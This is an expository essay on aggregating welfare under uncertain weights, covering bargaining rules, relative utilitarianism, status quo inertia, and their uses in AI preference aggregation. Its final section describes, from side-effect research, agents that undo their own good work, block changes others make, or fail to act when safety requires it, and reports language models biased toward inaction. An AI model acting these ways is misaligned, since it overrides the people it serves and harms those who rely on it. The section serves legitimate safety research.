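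This result answers the objection that comparisons between people can never be inferred from choices. It doesn't help a planner who is still deciding what W should contain, because the observer needs a planner whose choices are already complete and consistent. The result also depends on the worst-case rule. Under the unanimity ranking alone, we could halve Ann's numbers and double her weight relative to Ben's without changing any comparison, however wide W was. The same is true of maximality and E-admissibility, so a planner who follows either rule has to justify the units in some other way. Mononen leaves open whether choices can reveal the units under other formulas for social welfare.

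### When Ann's own number is uncertain

So far Ann and Ben have had exact welfare numbers. But a person may be unable to rank all of their own options, or the planner may know that person's preferences only roughly. Danan therefore gives each person a set of possible utility functions and asks how society could use these sets to rank options. The impossibility theorem mentioned earlier applies to this setting. Under the theorem, completeness and independence conflict given three modest conditions, one of which is that society does not always treat all options as equally good.

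The proof shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose moving from y to x certainly gives Ann 3 points and Ben 1. Independence and the other conditions imply that only the possible gains matter, and that a ranking that holds for a wide range of gains still holds when the range narrows. Now suppose instead that Ann's gain could be anything from −3 to 3 and Ben's anything from −1 to 1. The possible gains from moving to x are then the same as those from moving to y, so a complete ranking has to treat x and y as equally good. The tie must remain when the ranges narrow back to the original gains, so society is indifferent between x and y, although x is certainly better for both people. The same argument applies to every pair, so society would treat all options as equally good.

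A gambler with known payoffs can avoid this conflict by picking one probability distribution from the set, which satisfies both completeness and independence. The planner can do the same with Ann and Ben's exact numbers by settling on w = 1/2. The conflict comes from gaps in what we know about each person's welfare, not from a wide W.

Society can give up completeness and keep independence. Danan proves that if it also respects unanimous preferences, and small changes in a lottery's odds never make its ranking jump, it must use a unanimity ranking with a unique set of weightings. In this ranking, one option ranks at least as high as another if its weighted sum is at least as high under every weighting and every choice of one utility function per person. If Ann's number for X could be anything from 7 to 9, X would no longer rank above an equal distribution of 5.2, because X's sum is only 5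 when w = 1/3 and Ann's number is 7.

Society can instead keep completeness and require independence only when the option mixed into the other two is certain to give everyone the same number. If society is also averse to inequality, in the sense already used for the worst-case rule, it must follow that rule, using each person's lowest possible number as well as the least favourable weighting. X would then score 5 instead of 5.33.

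The worst-case rule discards information about how options compare. In an example from *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2010), a person's utilities for x and y may be 1 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 0. Each option's utility may be 0 or 1, so the rule ties them at 0, even though x is never worse than y and may be better. The paper also shows that if society's range of utilities for an option depends only on each person's range for it, uncertainty about anyone with positive weight remains even under a single weighting. For example, if X gives Ann 7 to 9 and the other person 4, weighting each by one half gives a sum anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5.

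### One ranking to defend and another to act on

Danan's two-stage remedy, which uses one ranking for coherence and another for decisions, adapts an idea that Gilboa and colleagues proposed for uncertain probabilities. Their first ranking may have gaps and is "objectively rational" only in the sense that a person could convince others that its preferences are right. Their second ranking is complete and "subjectively rational", meaning that others could not convince the person that its preferences are wrong.

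Two conditions connect the incomplete ranking and the complete one. Consistency means that the complete ranking preserves every comparison in the incomplete one. Caution means that the complete ranking places a sure payoff at least as high as a gamble unless the incomplete ranking places the gamble at least as high as the sure payoff. Together with the standard axioms for each ranking, these conditions imply that both rankings come from the same set of probabilities. Unanimity across that set gives the incomplete ranking, and the worst-case rule gives the complete one.

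Danan adapts the theorem by replacing sure payoffs with equal distributions, and calls the new condition egalitarian default. Every admissible weighting ranks X at least as high as any equal distribution of 5.33 or less, so by consistency X is worth at least 5.33. For any higher equal distribution, at least one admissible weighting ranks X lower, so by the default X is worth at most 5.33. X is therefore worth exactly its worst-case score, and the planner again chooses Z. Inequality aversion now follows from the default instead of being assumed.

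The two rankings also accommodate Diamond's objection. The incomplete ranking satisfies independence and leaves an outright gift to Ann and the coin flip unranked. The complete ranking then places the coin flip higher.

The two-stage theorem carries over, but its main condition means something different when applied to welfare. A gambler who defaults to the sure payoff is being careful with their own money, while a planner who defaults to equality requires anyone proposing an unequal option to show that it is better under every admissible weighting. That requirement is a moral position, and Ann, who would get 8 under X, could reasonably ask the planner to defend it.

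Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution is a demanding condition. Without it, consistency allows the planner to act on a smaller set of weightings than the one the planner uses to justify choices to others. For example, the planner could defend a preference only if it holds for every w from 1/3 to 2/3, but choose by the worst case for w between 0.45 and 0.55. X would score 5.8, Y 5.6 and Z 5.5, so the planner would choose X.

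Danan offers another relaxation, under which one option ranks at least as high as another whenever its lowest and highest weighted sums are both at least as high. Each option's score is then α times its lowest sum plus 1 − α times its highest, for some fixed α between 0 and 1. Z scores highest only if α is above 7/8. X scores highest if α is between 1/2 and 7/8, and Y if it is below 1/2. The planner therefore needs a strong presumption in favour of equality to choose Z, and cannot derive it from the theory of probability.

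## What can be chosen when people's welfare scales share no common unit?

The weights in W have meaning only once the units of Ann's and Ben's welfare are fixed. If Ann's welfare is moved to a scale three times as fine and the planner keeps the same W, each weighting counts any given change in her welfare three times as much as before.

| Option | Ann, on the new scale | Ben | Sum at w = 1/3 | Sum at w = 2/3 |
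|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 4 | 10.67 | 17.33 |
| Y | 6 | 10 | 8.67 | 7.33 |
| Z | 16.5 | 5.5 | 9.17 | 12.83 |

X now ranks above Y and Z under every admissible weighting, although nothing about Ann has changed. A planner who didn't know about the switch would choose X and think the choice indisputable. If the planner knew, they could cancel the switch by letting w range from 1/7 to 2/5 instead.

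Even a complete record of what Ann would choose among lotteries would not reveal the unit of her welfare scale or a change in it. Two scales rank all lotteries alike by expected welfare exactly when one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, proves the same result for reward functions and policies.

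If the planner regards every unit as equally legitimate, every ratio between the two weights is admissible, and one option ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates it. Burning Rome and sparing it are then unranked, and so are X, Y and Z.

Sen proved in 1970, as Baccelli recounts in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022), that no method can produce a complete ranking of three or more options from separate welfare scales if it meets three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it does not simply copy one person's ranking, and it ranks any two options using only people's welfare under those two. The rules economists have proposed for separate scales drop the last condition. They measure each person's welfare against something outside the pair, such as what that person would get if no one agreed on anything, or the best that person could hope for.

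### Multiplying the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied people who could all gain by agreeing on an option but wanted different ones. If they fail to agree, each gets a known amount of welfare, and these amounts form the fallback point. Nash's rule chooses the option with the highest product of their gains over that point.

If Ann and Ben would both have 0 without an agreement, the products are 32 for X, 20 for Y and 30.25 for Z, so the rule chooses X. On Ann's finer scale they are 96, 60 and 90.75, so the rule still chooses X. Nash's rule is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying one person's numbers by a positive constant never changes its choice, because the constant multiplies every product equally. But the choice does depend on the fallback point. If Ben would have 3 without an agreement and Ann still 0, the products are 8 for X, 14 for Y and 13.75 for Z, and the rule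 chooses Y.

Nash proved that, when the menu contains every lottery over its options, only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies four conditions. It never picks an option if another is better for everyone, and it treats people alike when their situations are symmetric. Its choice doesn't change when someone's welfare is measured in a different unit, or when options it did not choose are removed.

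The rule implies welfare weights even though the planner sets none. Let g be Ann's gain over the fallback under some option and h be Ben's. A small change that gives Ann a more and Ben b more raises the product gh by about ha + gb. Dividing by gh gives a/g + b/h. Under the rule, a small change is therefore an improvement exactly when this weighted sum of gains and losses is positive. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain over the fallback.

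If the menu includes lotteries, then under these weights the rule's choice has the highest weighted sum on the menu, as a utilitarian would want. If another option had a higher sum, a lottery giving a tiny chance of that option and otherwise the rule's choice would be a small change with a positive weighted sum. It would raise the product, so the rule would have chosen it instead. The rule's choice is also egalitarian in the same weights, because each person's weighted gain equals 1.

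With a fallback of (0, 0), the rule selects the lottery that gives X a probability of 2/3. Each person's expected gain is 6, so the product of the gains is 36 and the implied weights are equal. On Ann's finer scale, the rule selects the same lottery, with gains of 18 and 6 and weights of 1/18 and 1/6. If Ben's fallback is 3 on the original scales, the rule lowers the probability of X to 5/12, which gives Ann an expected 4.5 and Ben 7.5. Each point added to Ben's fallback moves half a point from Ann to Ben.

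Without lotteries, the utilitarian half of the result can fail badly. X wins among X, Y and Z with gains of 8 and 4, so the implied weights are 1/8 and 1/4. These correspond to w = 1/3, and at that weight X is the worst of the three.

AI developers use the implied weights directly when they train one model on several goals. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that recomputes the weights at every step of a language model's training to keep each reward's weight times its gain close to 1.

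### A weight set that survives a change of unit

A planner who likes Nash's approach can still admit a set W of weightings. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, raise each person's gain to the power of that person's weight and multiply the results. One option is better than another only if its product is higher under every weighting in W. If W contains a single weighting, this is Nash's rule with possibly unequal weights. If W contains every weighting, the rule permits any option unless another is better for everybody.

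The weights now apply to proportional changes, so a 1% rise in Ann's gain counts for between half and twice as much as a 1% rise in Ben's, whatever units the clerks use. With a fallback of (0, 0), X, Y and Z are still unranked against one another, and tripling Ann's numbers does not affect how they compare.

Much can depend on people's fallbacks, which Nakada and Nakamura fix at zero for everyone. If Ben's fallback is 3, Z's weighted product is 3.25 at w = 1/3 and 4.23 at w = 2/3, against 2.00 and 4.00 for X. Because the logarithms of the products are linear in w, checking these two ends is enough to show that Z ranks above X under every admissible weighting. The planner can therefore rule out X without learning more about how Ann's welfare compares with Ben's.

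### Measuring against each person's best

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. It divides each person's gain over the fallback by the largest gain that person could get from any option that leaves nobody below the fallback. When lotteries are available, the rule chooses the best option that gives everyone the same fraction of their largest gain. For a short list of options without lotteries, we can choose the one where the lowest fraction anyone gets is highest.

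Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, adds up the same fractions and chooses the option with the highest total. With a fallback of (0, 0), the most Ann can get is 8 and the most Ben can get is 10. Their fractions of those amounts are 1 and 0.4 for X, 0.25 and 1 for Y, and 0.69 and 0.55 for Z. Z's smaller fraction is larger than that of X or Y, but X has the highest total, 1.4.

The last column of the table adds an option that gives Ann 16 and Ben nothing. None of the rules chooses it.

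| Rule | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (0, 3) | Fallback (0, 0), with (16, 0) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: highest product of gains | X | Y | X |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky: highest lowest fraction | Z | Z | X |
| Peitler: highest sum of fractions | X | Y | Y |

Once Ann could in principle have 16, X gives her only half of her best. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore switches from Z to X, which is better for her. Under Peitler's rule, each point of Ann's welfare now counts half as much as before, so the choice moves from X to Y, which is worse for her. Both choices change even though neither rule gives Ann 16.

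Kalai and Smorodinsky's key axiom, monotonicity, requires that a person not end up worse off when the menu grows so that they could do better at every level of the other person's welfare. To satisfy it, Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up Nash's condition that removing unchosen options must not change the choice.

The rules also respond differently to people who dislike risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie. One person's welfare equals their share, and the other, who is risk-averse, has welfare equal to the square root of their share. The risk-averse person gets 1/3 of the pie under Nash's rule, 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and only 1/4 under the rule that adds up each person's fraction of their best possible welfare. The paper mistakenly describes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as giving up scale-invariance. Multiplying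 a person's welfare numbers by ten also multiplies their best by ten, so the fraction stays the same.

Peitler objects that neither of the two older rules could guide an arbitrator who follows the standard theory of choice under risk. Such an arbitrator values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, so a lottery can never be better than all of them. An option that the arbitrator would choose without lotteries must therefore remain acceptable once lotteries are allowed. Nash's rule violates this condition for Ann and Ben, because it chooses X from the original menu but not once the lottery worth 6 to each person is available. Peitler proves that the sum of fractions is the only rule that meets this condition and five others, including scale-invariance and a weaker form of Nash's independence. Under the weaker form, removing unchosen options does not change the choice as long as each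 person's best level of welfare is still possible.

Diamond's coin flip is the obvious objection. Peitler's first answer is close to Broome's, that the welfare numbers should already include how much people care about even treatment. A coin also settles ties and restrains biased arbitrators. To set these considerations aside, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator flips the coin in secret. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases, though this is not evidence that they are right to do so.

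Peitler's rule also allows very unequal results. If two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, the rule counts every division of the whole dollar as equally good, including giving one of them everything.

### Best and worst of what?

When there is no fallback point, the planner can use relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then adds the scores across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms and explain why pairs of options can't be ranked in isolation. If preferences are the only evidence, we can learn that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does only by seeing how both compare x and y with other options.

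The planner still has to decide which other options count. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, by Peitler and Karl Schlag, starts from two of Arrow's conditions. Under the first, the ranking of a menu may depend only on people's preferences over that menu. Under the second, removing options from a menu must not change the ranking of the rest. No rule can satisfy both and also follow the standard axioms for risk, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. Relaxing the second condition leads to a menu-based rule, which takes each person's best and worst options from the current menu. Relaxing the first leads to a setting-based rule, which takes them from everything that could ever be an option. In each case, the relaxed condition still applies to "comparable" options, meaning those that every person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the rest.

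For Ann and Ben, the menu-based rule gives X and Y a score of 1 each and Z 0.83. The setting-based rule also depends on the range of welfare each person could have. If Ann's welfare could run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 20, X scores 1.00, Z 0.83 and Y 0.70. If the ranges are swapped, Y scores highest. These two cases give the same rankings as w = 2/3 and w = 1/3, the two ends of W. A planner who is sure only that neither person's range is more than twice the other's is therefore left with the original weight set and three unranked options.

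The menu-based rule avoids this difficulty by ignoring a lot of information. When the menu has two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. The paper gives a case, credited to Pearce, where this would be disastrous. Option x gives four children 1,001 toys each, and the fifth child dies of an illness. Option y gives the four children 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. The menu-based rule picks x by four to one. The setting-based rule picks y if the possible outcomes include some in which the other children die, because one more toy is then a tiny part of each child's range.

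The setting-based rule can reject a policy that raises total consumer surplus, which is what customers are willing to pay minus what they do pay. A firm charges one group of customers $35 and another $20, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. The single price would raise total consumer surplus from $71,250 to $82,500. But as a fraction of what each group's surplus would be if the firm sold at cost, the first group's surplus would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 and the second's would fall from 0.25 to 0.06. If the groups are equally large, the setting-based rule would let the firm keep charging two prices.

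Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, where people would never agree to some outcomes outside the menu, and the setting-based rule for governments, which face a long series of yes-or-no decisions and need them to be consistent. They also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

### Does scale-invariance avoid comparing people?

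Scale-invariance guarantees only that the clerks' units don't matter. Each of these rules still trades Ann's welfare against Ben's at some rate, and the fallback point or the range of possible outcomes sets that rate.

Karni and Weymark (2024) defend relative utilitarianism in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Society must then be indifferent between two lotteries whenever two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They call the use of this measure to compare people a normative judgement, and accept that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if people's capacities differ. They cite Robbins in support.

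Baccelli similarly argues that dropping independence allows comparisons between people's welfare that the full condition rules out. If so, dropping independence and comparing people's welfare are not really alternative ways to escape Arrow's impossibility, although social choice theorists usually present them that way. The only ranking that makes no comparison between people puts one option above another only when nobody loses, and it cannot rank X, Y and Z.

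The question is then who chooses the reference points. Nash's rule favours whoever would lose least by walking away. That may be a fair way to predict how two firms will settle, but it is a poor reason to give a patient less care. Using existing arrangements as the fallback favours the people they already suit. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) points out that bargainers often try to improve their fallback to get a better deal.

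According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, designers of machine learning systems have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit. Developers who balance several tasks within one model commonly use "no update to the model" as the fallback. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead lets the objectives compete first and uses the result as the fallback. This removes one arbitrary choice but favors the objectives that compete well.

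If the units mean something, scale-invariance is a defect. Peitler shows that dropping it and fully restoring Nash's independence leads to the plain sum of welfare numbers, which suits cases where the numbers are amounts people would pay. A planner who can defend the range from 1/3 to 2/3 also knows something about how Ann's points compare with Ben's, which a scale-invariant rule would ignore.

### Learning systems without a common scale

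An AI system that infers people's goals from their behaviour has the same problem as the planner. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider a system that must find one policy (a plan for how to act in every situation) for people with different reward functions. If the system adds up the reward functions, the result depends on their units, which observation can't reveal.

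One solution is to compare people's rankings of the policies instead of their welfare. Each policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that all the possible policies together fill a many-sided solid. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies that the person likes no better. The max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank is highest. The policy at the solid's centre of mass always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every person, so the chosen policy does too. No higher guarantee holds in general.

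If X, Y and Z are the only actions in a single situation, the policies are the lotteries over them. The rule selects X with probability 0.57 and Y with probability 0.43, which each person likes at least as much as 56% of all the lotteries. If Z were impossible, the rule would give X and Y equal chances. Z is worse by Ben's standards than by Ann's, so lotteries that include it raise Ben's ranking of everything else, and to compensate Ann, the rule makes X more likely. Measuring by volume removes the units, but the result still depends on which options are possible.

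Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers gave their rewards randomly different scales. Adding up the rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality, compared with 0.02 for the max-quantile rule. Adding raw rewards can therefore produce very unequal results when the scales are arbitrary. But the researchers measured inequality after putting everyone's results on a scale from 0 to 1, and they did not test relative utilitarianism, which adds up rewards on that scale. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer ranks to relative utilitarianism.

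Later work has partly returned to adding up utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *Policy Aggregation*, estimates each person's utilities from their choices between pairs of options. In its model, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time has a utility difference of 1, and someone who picks it 95% of the time has a difference of 3. This fixes the unit, but the unit measures how consistently people choose. If two people have the same amount at stake, the one who answers more carefully can therefore count three times as much.

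*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also takes the sum of users' utilities as the goal of training on human feedback, and cites Harsanyi's theorem in support. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that standard training does not reach that goal. If people's utilities are linear in the features the model uses, and training and deployment involve the same questions, a model trained on everyone's pooled answers has the same effect on welfare as one that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen person. When people answer consistently, the strength of their preferences then has no influence.

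Copying a random person has the same weakness as a majority vote on the children's toys. In the worst case, where a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, it loses almost all the available welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the method lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. However, those strengths were estimated from how consistently people chose, so the measured loss depends on the same assumption about units.

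## Should things stay as they are when no change is better under every weighting?

Bargaining rules use the existing arrangement only as a baseline for measuring gains. Under the inertia rule, the planner leaves the existing arrangement only for an option that is better under every weighting in W. If Ann and Ben now have Z, the planner keeps Z, because neither X nor Y is better under every weighting. By the same test, the planner would keep X or Y if either were already in place, so the result depends entirely on the starting point.

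### Bewley's assumption

The rule comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He dropped the axiom of completeness, so a person may leave two gambles unranked, and added an inertia assumption that the person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it.

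*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains why the extra assumption of inertia is needed. Without completeness, a person can make a series of decisions that don't fit together, and inertia prevents this. Inertia is also a form of caution, since someone who doubts that a change would help has little reason to make it.

A lottery over two options can be better than the status quo under every weighting even when neither option is. A planner who can use lotteries will therefore replace Z with the lottery over X and Y that is worth 6 to each person. If the status quo is X or Y, the planner will still keep it, because no lottery is better than either of them under every weighting.

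Bewley's assumption offers no guidance when several options are better than the status quo. If Ann and Ben now have 3 each, X, Y and Z are all better under every weighting. A planner who takes whichever becomes available first will keep it, even after the other two become available.

### Axioms for choosing with a status quo

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, start from choices instead of beliefs. In their model, what a person chooses may depend on both the menu and the status quo, if there is one. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, simplify the axioms, and the two versions are equivalent when the number of options is finite. The simpler version has three axioms:

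- While the status quo stays the same, removing options from the menu doesn't change the choice among the rest, provided that at least one of the chosen options remains.
- A person who would leave x for y would choose only y from that pair if there were no status quo. And a person who may choose y from a menu when x is the status quo would choose only y if y were the status quo.
- A status quo that the person would never insist on keeping, and that is worse than some other option, doesn't affect the choice.

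The last axiom fits a person who will be homeless unless they accept a job in Boston or San Diego. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that it is less convincing if the person already has a job in New York. Even if they would leave that job for either offer, living in a big city on the East Coast might affect how they compare the two.

People who satisfy these axioms choose as if they had a list of criteria. They leave the status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion, and among such options they choose the one with the highest total. Without a status quo, they choose the option with the highest total from the whole menu.

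If the criteria are the weighted sums at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, this is almost the inertia rule, except that it allows an option to tie with the status quo on one criterion. It also fills Bewley's gap. A planner starting from (3, 3) may choose X or Y, which each total 12, but not Z, which totals 11.

*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) combines this approach with Bewley's. In one version, the person uses a large set of probabilities to decide whether to leave the status quo, then applies the worst-case rule with a smaller set contained in the first. A planner who uses weights from 1/3 to 2/3 for the first step and from 0.45 to 0.55 for the second would move from (3, 3) to X.

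### What the rule protects

If W represents disagreement, everyone with an admissible view can veto any change, so none of them has to accept one that makes things worse by their own weighting. If W represents ignorance, every permitted change raises the true weighted sum, whatever the true weight is. Individuals can still lose, however. In a move from Z to (8, 4.5), Ben loses 1 point, but Ann gains 2.5, which outweighs his loss even if he counts double.

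People can also predict what the planner will do. Under Y, Ben knows he will keep his 10 points unless a change would give Ann more than twice what he would lose. Predictability matters if people have planned their lives around a pension or a tax rule.

If the planner changes options only when the new one is better under every weighting, each new option is better under every weighting than all the earlier ones, so the planner never returns to an option already left. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study a weaker rule, which allows any option at least as good as a reference point, such as the previous choice if it is still available. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, defends keeping the status quo as a way for people with incomplete preferences to avoid harm, which bears on whether anyone can lead the planner into a sure loss.

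Inertia need not be a mistake in reasoning. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Masatlioglu and Ok describe, almost half of the participants chose the first of two goods when offered both, but about 90% kept it when they already had it. Behavioural economists usually infer that owning something changes people's preferences. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that if preferences changed in this way, we could no longer judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off. Mandler also shows that fixed but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends this kind of explanation to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it.

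But people who keep what they have bear the cost themselves. When a planner keeps Y, Ann bears the cost.

### Whom the rule favours

Suppose Y is in place and a new option would give Ann and Ben 7 points each. Ann would gain 5 and Ben would lose 3, so the planner refuses, because 5 is less than twice 3. If X were in place, the planner would accept the same option, because Ben would gain 3 and Ann would lose only 1. The rule gives double weight to whoever would lose from a change, so it favours people who already do well under the present arrangement. It protects Ben's 10 points just as much whether he got them through a fair agreement, an accident or an old injustice.

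Under the inertia rule, the status quo matters more as W widens. With a single weighting, it matters only when it ties for best. If W contains every weighting, the planner makes a change only when everybody gains, so a society in which one person owns nearly everything could stay that way forever. Under the worst-case rule, by contrast, a wider W moves the planner towards equality.

Keeping Y is also a choice, and it would fail the test that the rule applies to changes, since Y is not better than X under every weighting. A defender of inertia therefore needs a reason to apply the test only to changes. The expense of change and the disappointment of people who made plans are losses of welfare, which a planner can include in the welfare numbers. If Ben would suffer from changing his plans, his number for X should be lower than 4. A presumption against change based on these losses would count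 them twice.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example that counts against dropping the presumption for the status quo whenever nobody considers it at least as good as the proposed reform. Two politicians each have 0 under the status quo. In one state of the world, a reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in the other state it does the reverse. Both think that the probability of the first state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Each expects 10 from the reform at the probability most favorable to that politician, so neither considers the status quo at least as good. But the reform gives them an average of −20 in both states. Each doubts the status quo only because of probabilities at which the other expects to lose from the reform, so their shared doubt is no reason to leave it.

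The rule can also prevent learning. The welfare effects of an untried option may be so uncertain that it stays unranked against the status quo, and the uncertainty remains as long as nobody tries it. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, weighs this drawback against the benefits of deferring to the status quo. He also studies a partial remedy, giving the new treatment to some people and adjusting the proportion as results come in.

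### A vote on a proposal

A status quo has an advantage in most comparisons because people already know how well it works. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, shows how much this can matter. A planner wants the highest average welfare, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale for everyone, so the weights are settled and the planner lacks only the welfare numbers for the proposal. Everyone must vote and chooses the policy that is better for them.

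Let v be the share of people who vote for the proposal. Let a be the supporters' average welfare under the status quo, b the opponents' average and s the average for everyone, so that s = va + (1 − v)b. Supporters would get more than they have now, but at most 1. Opponents would get less than they have now, but at least 0. Average welfare under the proposal must therefore lie between

va and v + (1 − v)b.

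This range always contains s, so we can't tell from the vote which policy is better. Since the proposal might be worse than the status quo, the worst-case rule keeps the status quo whatever the vote. The inertia rule does the same, because the proposal is never better in every possible case.

For the regret rule, the largest possible loss from keeping the status quo is the upper limit minus s, or v(1 − a). The largest possible loss from adopting the proposal is s minus the lower limit, or (1 − v)b. The rule adopts the proposal when the first of these is larger, which simplifies to

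v > s.

The proposal therefore needs a share of votes equal to average welfare under the status quo. The table shows the rules applied to two invented towns.

| | Town with low welfare | Town with high welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting for the proposal | 40% | 60% |
| Supporters' average welfare now | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Opponents' average welfare now | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average welfare now | 0.32 | 0.68 |
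| Possible average under the proposal | 0.08 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.92 |
| Largest regret from keeping the status quo | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Largest regret from adopting the proposal | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Worst-case and inertia rules | Keep | Keep |
| Regret rule | Adopt | Keep |
| Majority vote | Keep | Adopt |

Inertia looks worst when nearly everyone wants the change. Suppose everyone now has a welfare of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99% vote for the proposal. Average welfare under the proposal is then between 0.297 and 0.993. The worst-case and inertia rules both keep the status quo, which avoids a possible loss of 0.003 but may give up a gain of up to 0.693.

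Manski notes that majority and supermajority rules ignore how well people are doing under the status quo, and he knows of no voting procedure whose threshold rises with status quo welfare. But such a threshold depends on what the planner takes to be the worst and best possible welfare. If the best possible welfare were twice as high as the planner had assumed, everyone's current welfare would be half as large on the scale, and the proposal would need only half as many votes.

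### When the default moves by itself

So far, the status quo has been a fixed pair of welfare levels. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben have Z, but a grant Ann relies on is about to expire. If the planner does nothing, her welfare will fall from 5.5 to 3.5. The planner can renew the grant and preserve Z, or switch to X or Y.

If the default is the present state, the planner renews the grant. If the default is what happens if the planner does nothing, its weighted sum is 4.83 at w = 1/3 and 4.17 at w = 2/3. X, Y and Z are all better than this default under every weighting, and the rule doesn't choose among them.

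AI safety researchers have met the same problem in trying to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects. One method penalises an agent for making the world different from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The agent then has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, including those that other people make. In the example of the grant, it would treat any change in Ann's or Ben's life as damage to repair.
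- **The world as it would be if the agent had never acted.** This can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In one example, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects the reward and puts the vase back. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that the agent would reverse its actions without considering the harm that the reversal might do.
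- **Inaction from the previous step onwards.** The agent then has no reason to undo anything, even when it should. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. The wind may then break a vase inside, but the agent gets the same penalty whether or not it closes the door.

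A planner who uses the last baseline treats each loss as part of the new status quo once it has happened. The planner would let Ann's grant expire whenever renewing it cost Ben more than half of what it gave her, and would afterwards protect Ben's position by refusing to restore the grant.

### An AI that acts all the time

For an AI system that acts continuously, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that a baseline of inaction at each step may discourage an agent from acting when safety requires it. A system that allocates hospital beds faces a similar problem, since patients keep arriving whether or not it acts.

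*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids this difficulty by defining the baseline as what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. People would go on running the hospital, so the baseline changes with circumstances. Because it starts from the moment the agent becomes available, the agent's own earlier decisions can't become the baseline. Anything worse than the baseline counts as detrimental.

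This works best soon after deployment. After ten years, nobody may know how the hospital would have developed without the system. Marklund and colleagues also measure value by one designer's preferences. A planner acting for many people would need a separate forecast for each of them. And if the service would have collapsed without the AI, almost every policy is better than the default, so the inertia rule excludes very little.

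Whoever defines the default has some control over the outcome, as with the fallback point in bargaining. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an AI agent's actions according to how they differ from a "safe default", the action that serves the same purpose with the least outside commitment. A contract fixes this default in advance, so the operator can't switch to a more convenient one after seeing the charge.

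Language models may also favour inaction without having any such rule. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. If a model answers "no" both times, the driver neither asks nor objects, so the friend kills the deer only in the second version.

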